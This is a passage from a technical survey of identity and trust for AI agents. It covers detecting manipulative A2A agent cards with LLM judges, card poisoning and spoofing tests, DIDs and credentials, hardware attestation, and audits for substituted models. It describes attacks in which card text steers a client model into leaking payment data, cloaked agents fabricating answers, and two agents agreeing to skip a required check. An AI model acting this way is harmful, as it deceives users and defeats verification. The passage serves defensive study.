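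The published detection rates are for the judge, which the team tested on three sets of cards. For the first, they took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for every manipulation in the table. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, it caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The second set was 260 manipulative cards, some blatant and some subtle, that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from scratch. Nine judges given the same prompt had recall ranging from 25.8% to 92.3% on this set. The third set was the 310 real cards, where the task was to pick out the 28 that the annotators had called suspicious or malicious.

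| Judge | Recall, 600 altered cards | Recall, 260 synthetic cards | Recall, 28 real cards | False positives, 282 benign real cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 100.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
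| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 63.5% | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 56.8% | 42.7% | 100.0% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

On the real cards, a judge could catch more bad cards by flagging more readily, but it would also reject more good ones. Phi-4 caught all 28 bad cards but also flagged 131 benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards but missed five of the 28. GPT-5.5 balanced the two kinds of error best, yet a client that blocked all 39 cards it flagged would have turned away the publishers of 14 benign ones.

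The 1.7% is probably too optimistic. The 60 originals were supposedly a random sample of the 282 benign real cards, so a judge should do about equally well on the sample and the full set. But all nine judges had a lower false positive rate on the sample, some by a wide margin. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the 60 and 25.9% of the 282, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Either the sampled cards were unusually easy or something else differed between the two tests. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and the rates on all 282 cards are the safer guide.

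The judges' detection rates also varied by type of manipulation. Ranking manipulation was the type the survey found in use. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of ranking manipulations, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57% and Phi-4 caught 17%.

A judge that reads only a card's text cannot catch a well-written lie, because an airline and a scammer can both write "Collects passport data for border checks." GPT-5.5 detected 98% of the deceptive skills that the team had inserted into real cards, but something in the text must have revealed the deception.

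### Experiments with misleading cards

The SECCARD tests measured whether a judge notices manipulation, not whether manipulation works on a client. Several demonstrations suggest that it can work. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), instructions in a card led a client's model to send a user's booking and payment details to an outside address. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a proof of concept with dummy agents, in which one agent's card was written to win it every task. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also cite a controlled test by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected clients to an attacker's address. These experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a client with defenses.

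In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests on a system built from the A2A project's own sample code, which they adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. One test covered card spoofing, in which an attacker uses a near-copy of a genuine card to attract tasks meant for the genuine agent. They generated genuine cards and ten near-copies of each, with changes such as a Cyrillic letter in the agent's name, a different host in its address or a slightly higher version number. When models had to pick the genuine card, they chose a near-copy 82% to 83% of the time, averaged across models.

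That sounds alarming, but someone who picked a card blindfolded would fail about nine times in ten. A follow-up test with fewer copies gave much the same picture:

| Near-copies beside the genuine card | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate of a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

So the models did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Part of the test gave them no way to identify the genuine card. A foreign letter or a strange host is a clue, but if two cards differ only in their version numbers, 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, nobody can tell from the text which is genuine. The cards also followed a template without signatures. A signature from a key that the client already trusted would have shown which card was genuine, so signed cards can help to prevent spoofing.

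Signatures can't solve capability cloaking, in which an agent has a harmless card but does something else when it gets a task. Li and colleagues placed one such agent in each test system. Its instructions were to invent all its answers, inflate the numbers and put a banner on top announcing that the data was fabricated. Even so, the attack succeeded every time by the benchmark's measure, which was whether the system remained unaware of the cloaked agent. Scores on ordinary tasks also fell:

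| Domain | Score without the cloaked agent | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 |

The 100% success rate comes from demonstration software that had no dedicated check of an agent's answers against its card. A commercial client might have one, but it would have to monitor what the agent does, because the card was flawless and the airline itself could have signed it. The client would also have to monitor the agent's behavior to detect an attacker who hijacks an honest agent after it has published an accurate card.

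### What so few cards can show

For a protocol with so much industry backing, 310 public cards is a small number, and other counts are small too. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) checked 22,341 hosts connected with companies that offer software interfaces, where agent cards ought to be common, and found 65 that served one. Cloudflare's staff looked for MCP server cards and API catalogues, two other kinds of file that help agents find services. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Jesus and Morrison report that the two together appeared on fewer than 15 sites in a dataset drawn from the 200,000 most visited domains.

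The numbers depend heavily on the counting method. Fifteen of Lane's 65 cards were at the old address that the protocol abandoned in 2025. Lane rated only ten of the 65 as fully conformant, but one of his checks marks a card down for using `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, so some of the cards he marked down may be correct. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues instead discarded cards without the version 1.0 fields, which would exclude many older ones. They also probed only registered domains, which can miss cards at addresses such as api.pictomancer.ai. Several of the cards in Pico's audit are at such addresses.

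Lane considers a published card one of the few signals of a company's readiness for agents that nobody can fake, since only the company's own host can serve it. Unless someone has broken into the host, the card does show who published it, but it doesn't prove that its contents are true. Some publishers don't use the card for A2A. The software company Pydantic, for example, has a card that points to a Model Context Protocol server instead. Lane suspects that many companies just want a standard place to describe what they offer to agents.

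The survey covered too few cards to estimate how common manipulation is. Even if the 310 were a random sample of all agent cards, finding one malicious card would fit a true rate anywhere from about one in 12,000 to one in 56. They aren't a random sample, because a public probe can't reach cards inside companies and private registries. A server can also show different cards to different visitors, so an attacker could have given the researchers a harmless one.

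The low count also reflects incentives. If few assistants choose agents from public cards, a scammer gains little by putting manipulative text in one. If people started letting their assistants pick an airline's agent, an insurer or a payment service this way, scammers would gain much more, and a 2026 survey would be a poor guide to what the cards contain.

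## Decentralised identifiers and third-party credentials for agents

Every statement on an agent card comes from the agent's publisher. A verifier who wants confirmation from someone else can ask for a verifiable credential, a statement about the agent, signed by an issuer, that anyone can check with the issuer's public key. A testing company could issue one stating that it examined the airline's agent in September. The credential has to refer to one particular agent, but A2A cards have no unique identifier. Several proposals therefore use a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that an operator can create without a central registrar and that others can use to look up the agent's public keys.

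### From a DID to a public key

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string with three parts, such as `did:web:airline.example:agents:documents`. The first part, `did`, marks the string as a DID. The second, `web`, is the method, a set of rules for creating and looking up DIDs of that type. The rest identifies the agent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, released version 1.0 of the format in 2022. In March 2026, version 1.1 reached the candidate stage, in which the W3C asks developers to try it out, according to Biometric Update's *W3C releases updated decentralized identifiers spec for comment*.

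The verifier's software passes the DID to a resolver, a program that follows the method's rules and returns a DID document. The airline's agent might have the document below. A real document would also include a line giving the format version, and its service address would begin with https.

```json
{
  "id": "did:web:airline.example:agents:documents",
  "controller": "did:web:airline.example",
  "authentication": [{
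    "id": "did:web:airline.example:agents:documents#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:airline.example:agents:documents",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkmM42…"
  }],
  "service": [{
    "id": "did:web:airline.example:agents:documents#a2a",
    "type": "AgentService",
    "serviceEndpoint": "airline.example/a2a"
  }]
}
```

`authentication` lists the public keys with which the agent can prove control of the DID, and `service` gives the address where the agent takes requests. The `controller` on the second line is the party that may change the document, in this case the airline. A contractor can therefore hold the private half of key-1 while the airline can still remove that key, as with DNSid's two key pairs. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) requires only the `id` field, so a valid document may contain only the DID.

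The woman's phone can use key-1 for proof of possession, but that shows only that someone controls the key, not who they are. This DID includes the airline's domain, but a DID of another type may be an opaque string such as `did:key:z6MkmM42…`. Sporny and colleagues note that a DID is unlikely to contain any information about its subject, and they leave it to other standards to connect DIDs with names that people recognise. The woman has to rely on an issuer for information about the operator.

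An operator needs to replace keys after a theft, or when an algorithm becomes unsafe. The controller rotates a key by publishing a new version of the document with key-2 in place of key-1. The DID stays the same, so credentials that refer to it remain usable. The controller retires the agent by deactivating the DID, and resolvers then report it as inactive. Some DID methods allow neither operation. Even when a method allows them, the verifier has to fetch the current document, because a phone that relies on yesterday's copy will accept a key that the airline replaced this morning.

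Someone who steals the key that controls the document could rotate the keys and lock the airline out. Aviary Tech's *Trust DID Web* describes a defence called pre-rotation, in which the controller commits to the next public key without revealing it, for example by publishing its hash. Resolvers then reject any other replacement key.

A company could also sell a DID and its private keys after its agent had collected two years of good credentials. The buyer's signatures would still pass every check, as a thief's would. Sporny and colleagues advise anyone who relies on a DID over time to check regularly that the intended party still controls it.

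### What the verifier relies on

The DID method determines whom the verifier has to trust for the agent's public key.

| Method | Where the document comes from | What the verifier relies on for the right key | When the key changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | The resolver computes it from the DID | The mathematics alone | The agent needs a new DID |
| did:web | A file on a web server | The domain registrar, DNS, the TLS certificate and the server | The operator edits the file |
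| Ledger-based | A database that several organisations keep jointly | Those organisations, and the resolver that reads the ledger | The controller adds a signed update |

A did:key identifier is itself an encoded public key, so no company can link the identifier to a different key. For the same reason, nobody can replace or revoke the key if it is stolen. The method therefore suits short-lived agents better than agents that gather credentials for years.

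An operator creates a did:web identifier by registering a domain, pointing it to a hosting service and storing the DID document there as `did.json`, according to the W3C Credentials Community Group's *did method web*. A did:web check therefore proves about as much as the TLS check on an agent card, and an intruder who takes over the server can put their own key in the file. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Trust DID Web* also criticises the method for lacking a tamper-resistant history. Like an A2A card, the current file can't show which key was valid on an earlier date.

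Newer methods keep the web server but rely on it less. *The did:webvh DID Method*, the current version of the foundation's proposal, adds a verifiable history to did:web without using a ledger. Another method, did:webs, includes in the DID an identifier whose security doesn't depend on the server. Trust over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) explains that an operator can publish the same identifier on several servers at once, and verifiers can treat the resulting DIDs as synonyms.

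A ledger is harder to falsify than a file on one server because many computers hold copies and only the controller's key can authorise a change. But most verifiers won't run one of those computers, so they depend on a resolver, often run by someone else, to report the ledger's contents correctly.

### Issuing and checking a credential

Suppose a testing company examines the airline's agent and signs this credential:

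```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "AgentTestCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:tester.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-02-28T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:airline.example:agents:documents",
    "operator": "Example Call Centres Ltd",
    "purpose": "Travel document checks",
    "testedVersion": "1.0.0"
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
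    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4127",
    "statusListCredential": "tester.example/status/3"
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "verificationMethod": "did:web:tester.example#key-4",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z5CK4DPN7…"
  }
}
```

Unlike the agent's DID document, the credential names the operator. It reaches the woman's phone in five steps:

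1. **Request.** The operator asks the testing company for a credential and proves control of the agent's DID.
2. **Examination.** The company checks the claims that it is about to sign. In *AgentDID* (2026), a design for agent credentials, the issuer tests which language model the agent runs on and then whether the agent can use the tools that it declares.
3. **Signing.** The company signs the credential with a key from its own DID document, here key-4, and the operator stores the file in a digital wallet.
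4. **Presentation.** The phone sends a fresh challenge. The agent's software puts the credential into a second file, a presentation, adds the challenge and the name of the intended recipient, and signs the whole with the agent's own key.
5. **Verification.** The phone resolves both DIDs and checks both signatures. It also confirms that the DID in `credentialSubject` is the one that signed the presentation, that today's date falls within the valid period and that the issuer hasn't revoked the credential.

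The signed challenge keeps a scammer from using a copied credential. In some designs, such as the one in *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the verifier also compares the permissions in the credential with the task the agent is trying to perform.

The testing company can't remove a credential from someone else's wallet, so it publishes revocations separately. The sample uses the W3C's Bitstring Status List format, in which the company publishes a long signed list of ones and zeros. The phone downloads the list and reads position 4127, where a one means the company has revoked this credential. Since each list covers many thousands of credentials, the download doesn't reveal to the company which agent the woman is dealing with. Other systems keep revocations on a ledger. If the phone can't reach the list, it must either reject an agent that may be genuine or accept a credential that the company may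 have revoked.

Credentials can also let their holders withhold information. In an example from Sporny and colleagues, the holder of a residence card reveals only her country of birth and uses a separate DID for each website. An agent could likewise prove that it had passed a test without revealing who runs it. This protects honest operators from tracking, but a verifier who wants the operator's name has to require it.

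A worthless credential can pass all these checks. A scammer can create a DID for a "Global Travel Certification Board" as easily as for an agent, and then use it to certify himself. The phone must already be set up to trust tester.example as an issuer.

### Language models in charge of the checks

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out such checks on each other. They built two "security domains" at the Technische Universität Berlin, each representing an organisation and containing two agents. One domain used the agent framework LangChain and the other used AutoGen, and all four agents ran on OpenAI models. Each agent had a wallet and a DID on BCovrin, a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. Each domain had its own resolver but ran no part of the ledger.

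An agent built up trust in stages:

1. The software that deployed the agent gave it a basic credential, which stated little more than that it was an agent.
2. The new agent contacted the issuer agent in its own domain. Each presented its credentials and checked the other's.
3. The issuer agent signed a richer credential for the newcomer, which could state its role, capabilities or authorisations.
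4. The new agent contacted an agent in the other domain over A2A, and the two exchanged and checked their richer credentials.

The other domain couldn't verify a basic credential because the deployment software's keys weren't on the ledger. It could verify a richer credential, but it had to trust the issuer agent that signed it.

Ordinary software did the cryptography, since a language model can't compute signatures. The language model ran the procedure by following steps written in plain English, and it determined when to request a credential, which tool to call and what to do with the result. The team chose this design partly because a model can interpret claims in free text, images or audio, so organisations wouldn't need to agree on a fixed format first. Free text would bring back the problem of cards that steer the model reading them, although a signature would show which issuer supplied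 the text.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues ran three tests with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which makes 840 runs across the four models. GPT-4.1 did well in two of the tests and poorly in the third:

| Test | Runs per model | Completion with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual check and new credential, LangChain domain | 100 | Low |
| Mutual check and new credential, AutoGen domain | 100 | Nearly all runs |
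| Mutual check between domains over A2A | 10 | Nearly all runs |

The agents had almost the same instructions in both domains, so the gap between the first two rows came largely from other parts of the system, including how each framework connected the model to its tools. Three kinds of failure blocked honest agents, but none let an impostor through. Some agents forgot data they had already received and asked for it again. Others completed the mutual check, then waited indefinitely instead of moving on to the new credential. In several runs the model dropped a required field or misspelled a name while passing a credential along, so the signature check failed.

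A more serious failure occurred in one of the 840 runs. An agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough to issue the credential, although their instructions required checks in both. Both agents were trying to cooperate, so the experiment didn't measure how often a real attacker could persuade the other agent to skip the check.

Relying on a model also made the procedure slow. Every credential passed through a model several times, while looking up DIDs and running the cryptographic tools took less than 1% of the total time. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend on their implementation. They plan to handle credentials in conventional code and use the model only to start dialogues, decide what to disclose and interpret claims. Models available in late 2026 would probably copy credentials more accurately than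 the older ones they used, but the change would still be worthwhile because a prompt can't make fixed code skip a mandatory check.

### Who decides which issuers to trust

One argument for DIDs is that ordinary identifiers depend on outside organisations. Sporny and colleagues point out that these organisations issue email addresses, phone numbers and account names, and can revoke them or go out of business. If an agent's identity were an account on one platform, its operator could lose the identity and every credential attached to it when the platform closed the account. With a portable DID, the operator could move the agent to another host and keep its credentials. A plain did:web identifier is less portable because it is tied to a domain name.

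Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a central registrar suits agents poorly. A central registrar works if everyone trusts it and the things it registers are stable. But operators copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar.

But if anyone can create an identifier, having one doesn't show that an agent is honest. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. Verifiers therefore rely on issuers, and someone has to decide which issuers belong on the trusted list. Whoever keeps a widely used list has much of the power that the registrar would have had, because an agent whose issuer isn't on it still has a DID but may find nobody willing to deal with it.

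The Berlin team leaves open how to find trustworthy issuers and who should appoint them. It suggests adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and companies. Indicio, which sells credential software, proposes machine-readable trust lists. In its example, a traveller's agent checks the airline agent's credential against such a list before booking a seat. Otsuka and colleagues report that Indicio's platform already issues credentials to agents. But according to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*, by September 2026 the company had demonstrated an AI agent checking a person's credential, while mutual authentication between agents was still planned.

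AGNTCY, an open-source identity framework for agents, lets each operator choose how much to depend on a central provider. It does not require a central authority to assign identifiers. Operators can use DIDs, accounts from companies such as Okta, Microsoft and Google, or A2A's fixed card addresses. Each identifier comes with data for looking it up and one or more verifiable credentials, called "badges". The badge format is the same for a Microsoft account as for a DID, but Microsoft can close the account.

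Trust lists do bring back central authorities, but they don't tie an agent's name to one authority as a registrar did. An agent can hold credentials from several issuers under one DID, so if one issuer fails or drops off a list, the operator can use a credential from another without changing the agent's DID.

### A single registry as the alternative

*InterSAGE* puts a registry at the centre from the start. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a Global Agent Registry that signs an "agent identity card" for every agent. Despite the name, this is a credential and not an A2A agent card. It has the form

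AIC = Sign_GAR(DID ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

where K_pub is the agent's public key, S_max is the largest set of permissions that the agent may ever use, and ‖ joins the parts into one text for the registry to sign. Before signing, the registry checks that it has enrolled the developer, that the code matches a given hash and that a human operator has logged in through a service such as Google or GitHub. It also records where the agent will run.

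A verifier then needs only the registry's key to check any agent's card. Permissions are also simple to work out, because two agents in a session can use only the permissions that appear on both cards. Revoking a card also revokes the cards of all agents its holder created, which would be hard to arrange among unconnected issuers.

A Google login is weak evidence about the operator, however, because it shows only that someone controls an account, and a scammer can open one in minutes. In the paper's handshake between agents, each agent signs a nonce that it chose itself, whereas in an ordinary proof of possession it would sign one chosen by the other agent. Someone who recorded a signed nonce might therefore replay it to a third agent within its 60-second lifetime.

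Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised registry would be catastrophic. They allow for a federation of several registries, but the registries would have to agree to recognise each other, and a verifier would again depend on a list of trusted issuers. They set out a design and leave formal proofs, speed measurements and simulated attacks to later work.

### What a certification credential proves

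If the woman's phone trusts the testing company and all its checks succeed, she can tell that the company vouched for this agent in September, named a contractor as its operator and tested version 1.0.0 for travel document checks. How far she can rely on that depends on what the company did before signing.

Some issuers vouch only for their own products. In *InterSAGE*, the author of a skill (a package of code that gives an agent some ability) signs the credential for it, and the registry's endorsement is optional. The signature shows where the code came from and which permissions it needs, but not whether the code is safe. Zou and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of the agent skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities.

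An issuer that tests the agent provides better evidence, but only about what it tested. *AgentDID*'s check of declared tools could confirm that the airline's agent can reach a database of entry rules. A more thorough test might send the agent a thousand sample passports and count its mistakes. Neither would show whether the contractor keeps copies of the passport numbers and sells them. The issuer can certify that the agent can do the job and that the operator has declared this job as the agent's purpose, but not that the operator will use it only for that.

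Certifications also become outdated. Suppose the contractor replaces the model on 2 October. The DID, key and credential stay the same, so every check still passes until the credential expires at the end of February. The issuer could revoke the credential earlier, but only if someone reported the change. The Eclipse Foundation's *Digital Identities* describes updating an agent's credentials as it gains certifications, and revoking them to end its access to a group. Both depend on the issuer knowing what has changed. Ramil and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator registers a valid DID, builds a good reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. If the operator has also compromised the issuer, it can have the new model certified too.

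A shorter validity period limits how long a credential can remain valid after the agent has changed, but it requires more frequent testing. The residence card in the W3C's examples is valid for a year, which makes sense for a document about a person's name and date of birth, but a year may be too long for a credential about an agent, because an operator can rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon.

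Putting a hash of the tested code into the credential would help too, but only if the verifier had evidence of which code was running. The hash wouldn't cover a model the agent reaches over the internet or instructions it loads later. It also wouldn't reveal a prompt injection, which leaves the code unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues find that none of the credentials now available to agents can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated by an attacker.

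## Proving which model and software are running

The contractor can change the agent's model, instructions and tools without invalidating its card, DID or credentials. A verifier who wants to know what system currently uses the agent's key therefore needs attestation, which is signed evidence about which software is running. Without attestation, she can try to infer the model from the agent's answers.

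### Four levels of identity

Each of the four levels of identity that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish has its own kind of record:

| Level | What it refers to | Typical record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and the training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until someone retrains the model |
| Agent | One configuration: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), persona and tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
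| Workload | One running process on a particular machine | Short-lived certificate or token | As long as the process runs |
| Delegated | What a person or organisation has authorised | Access token | As long as the authorisation |

Two agents can match at one level and differ at another. If the contractor also sells travel insurance, its sales agent may run on the same weights as the document agent but with a different system prompt. At busy times, the document agent may run as hundreds of workloads, all with the same model and prompt.

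A model card, the usual record of a model, describes the model's training data, intended uses and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card.

### How AgentDID tests an agent

In the credential design *AgentDID*, an issuer tests the agent before signing its credential, and the verifier tests the agent again just before they interact. The issuer first confirms that a known party created and manages the agent. It then checks the model using a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's text. The software embeds the pattern using a private parameter, and anyone can detect it using a public one. The issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and accepts the claimed model if the reply contains the right watermark.

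Next, the issuer sends test queries to each tool the agent declares and runs standard benchmarks. The credential records each benchmark's name, version and score, with a link to the full report. The paper's sample credential lists an agent's AgentBench scores as 0.785 out of 1 overall and 0.68 on operating-system tasks.

When another agent wants to deal with this one, it checks the credential and the usual signed challenge, and then runs two more tests:

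1. **Readiness probe.** The verifier sends a small task with a deadline. In the paper's example, the agent has to summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's hash with another. The verifier recomputes the hash itself and uses a language model to judge the rest.
2. **Context check.** Both sides compute a hash of their conversation so far, and the agent signs its own. If the hashes differ, one side has lost or changed part of the history.

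Each test depends on an assumption that a dishonest operator could break:

| Test | What a pass shows | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The reply to the issuer carried the model's watermark | The agent uses the same model for its real work |
| Tool queries | The declared tools worked on the day of the test | The agent has no undeclared tools that matter |
| Benchmarks | The agent's score on those tasks | The operator didn't use a better model for the test |
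| Readiness probe | Something at that address can do the small task in time | The same software will do the real task |
| Context check | The agent's software holds the same transcript | The model works from that transcript |

The contractor could run a cheap model for passengers and forward the issuer's prompt to the watermarked model. The watermark may also not distinguish versions of a model, because a developer could keep the same private parameter after an update. The context check covers only text that both sides have, so it misses the operator's private system prompt and any web page the agent read between messages.

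*AgentDID* includes a proof that an attacker has a negligible chance of passing off a false identity or state. The proof assumes that the issuer and the agent's controller are honest and that the signatures, hash function and watermark are secure. It also defines readiness entirely by what the verifier can observe, so an agent that passes the probe counts as ready regardless of what it does next.

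In the evaluation, registering a DID on an Ethereum test network took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network. A complete check between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, roughly half of it for authentication, which was mostly waiting for the blockchain. That time stayed stable as the number of simultaneous pairs rose from one to 50. No agent in the experiments lied about its model or tools, so the results don't show how often the tests would catch one that did.

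### Attesting the running process

Companies can already identify workloads without relying on information the workloads supply about themselves. SPIFFE is a standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is the software that usually issues them. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a SPIRE helper program on each machine inspects any process that requests an identity. It checks details such as the user account, the cloud machine and the digest of the container image, the package of code from which the process started. If these match what an administrator registered, the process receives a short-lived certificate or token. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get the airline agent's identity just by requesting it. The payments company Block runs this system in production.

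In late 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed a similar feature for its cloud customers. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS assigns each workload an identity based on evidence from the service that runs it. The workload can identify itself to outside companies with a SPIFFE-compliant token or certificate. Customers can tell apart agents that share a role in AWS's access system and trace an action to a single workload. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS intends every agent and sub-agent to have a verifiable identity. An earlier AWS feature already provided a signed token identifying the account and the virtual machine or function behind a request.

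This does much to solve the problem of twenty agents sharing one key, but it helps less with detecting that an agent has changed. AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, which predates the preview, describes an agent's identity as an anchor that persists across deployment environments. That is convenient for permissions and logs, but it means that a familiar identity is not evidence that the deployment is unchanged. Even checking the image digest misses any system prompt or model that the code accesses over the network. Otsuka and colleagues say that such checks authenticate the container of an identity but not its content.

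### Model hashes and secure hardware

One approach is to put a hash of the model in the identity record. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that includes a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the DID document, so that any modification invalidates the identity. But a passenger's phone can't read the weights on the contractor's server to check the hash. The hash also changes completely when a provider compresses the model's weights to save memory, as many do, even if the model's answers hardly change. This compression is called quantisation.

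Secure hardware can supply the missing evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer in which a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out how it produces an attestation:

1. The hardware loads a program and records a hash of it, the measurement m.
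2. The program takes an input x, such as the woman's question about entry rules, and produces a response r.
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), and the hardware platform signs a document containing m and d.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the platform's published key, compares m with the hash of the source code she expects, and recomputes d from the question and the answer.

If the operator changes the program, m no longer matches, and if they change the response afterwards, d no longer matches. The team altered the code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time.

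However, the system proves only that a particular guardrail, a filter that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, ran before the response went out. The developer's own agent loads after the measurement, so the system does not attest it, and it stays secret because developers regard their prompts as proprietary. In the experiments, the program called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the hardware could attest the code that made the call but not the model that produced the response.

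On a set of toxic chats, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A malicious developer can also repeatedly test ways to get past the guardrail, because its code has to be public. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting a valid proof as proof of safety.

To attest the model too, the provider has to run it inside the protected environment, which now includes recent NVIDIA graphics processors. The cost in speed can be small:

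- Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput by 2.9%, and with a single request by 15.4%.
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% on newer B200 processors with well-configured software, and 30–40% with standard software and settings. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they didn't test whether the protection withstands an attack.
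- *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.18 seconds for a complete attestation of both the main processor and an H200 graphics processor.

Jin and colleagues measured a larger slowdown of 25–38% on a different system, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Each attestation added about a tenth of a second. They also needed a server that cost 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

Trust is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed for a provider that serves many users on suitable hardware. Cai and colleagues note that attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer. Someone also has to publish the hashes of the correct software and weights, or the verifier has nothing to compare m with. If the model is proprietary, the woman has to rely on its developer or an auditor to say which model a hash stands for.

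According to Asad and Grunseid, the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch. If a program later reads weights or a system prompt from a disk, its designers have to make it hash those files and include the hashes in what the hardware signs. Otsuka and colleagues observe that hardware attestation doesn't prove that an agent is the only one with its identity, since an operator can run the same program on many machines.

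### Detecting a different model from its answers

Most agents don't run on attested hardware, and many operators rent a model through an API that returns only text. A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Asking the model what it is isn't a reliable way to detect this. When Cai and colleagues used system prompts to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

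Comparing the style of answers can detect crude substitutions of one model for another. Classifiers can tell models from different families apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues trained them to separate models from quantised versions of themselves, accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. A statistical comparison of large samples did better on some large models, but detection fell to chance when the provider used the quantised version for only 20% of answers.

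A provider can also recognise an auditor's standard questions and send those to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It also requires a copy of the claimed model for comparison.

Honest providers complicate matters because they run the same model with different settings. One important setting is temperature, which controls how readily a model chooses less likely words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, collects one response to each, and runs the claimed model on her own computer to calculate how surprising each response is. For a response with L tokens (words or parts of words), the score at temperature T is

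z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²), summed over t = 1 … L

where sₜ is the surprise of the token that came back, Hₜ is the average surprise the claimed model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A typical response from the claimed model scores near zero.

The auditor then picks the temperature that brings the sum of all scores closest to zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so this step removes most of the settings' effect. Individual responses from a substitute still stand out. The auditor counts the responses that score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than she would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

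On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. The detection rates below are for a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of 200 requests with something else:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
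| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

These are good results for an audit that costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Under the same conditions, with short answers, adapted versions of two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions. But the weakest row is relevant to agents, since an operator might well leave an old release running after announcing a new one. Even when a quarter of the long answers came from the old release, the audit caught it at most 7% of the time.

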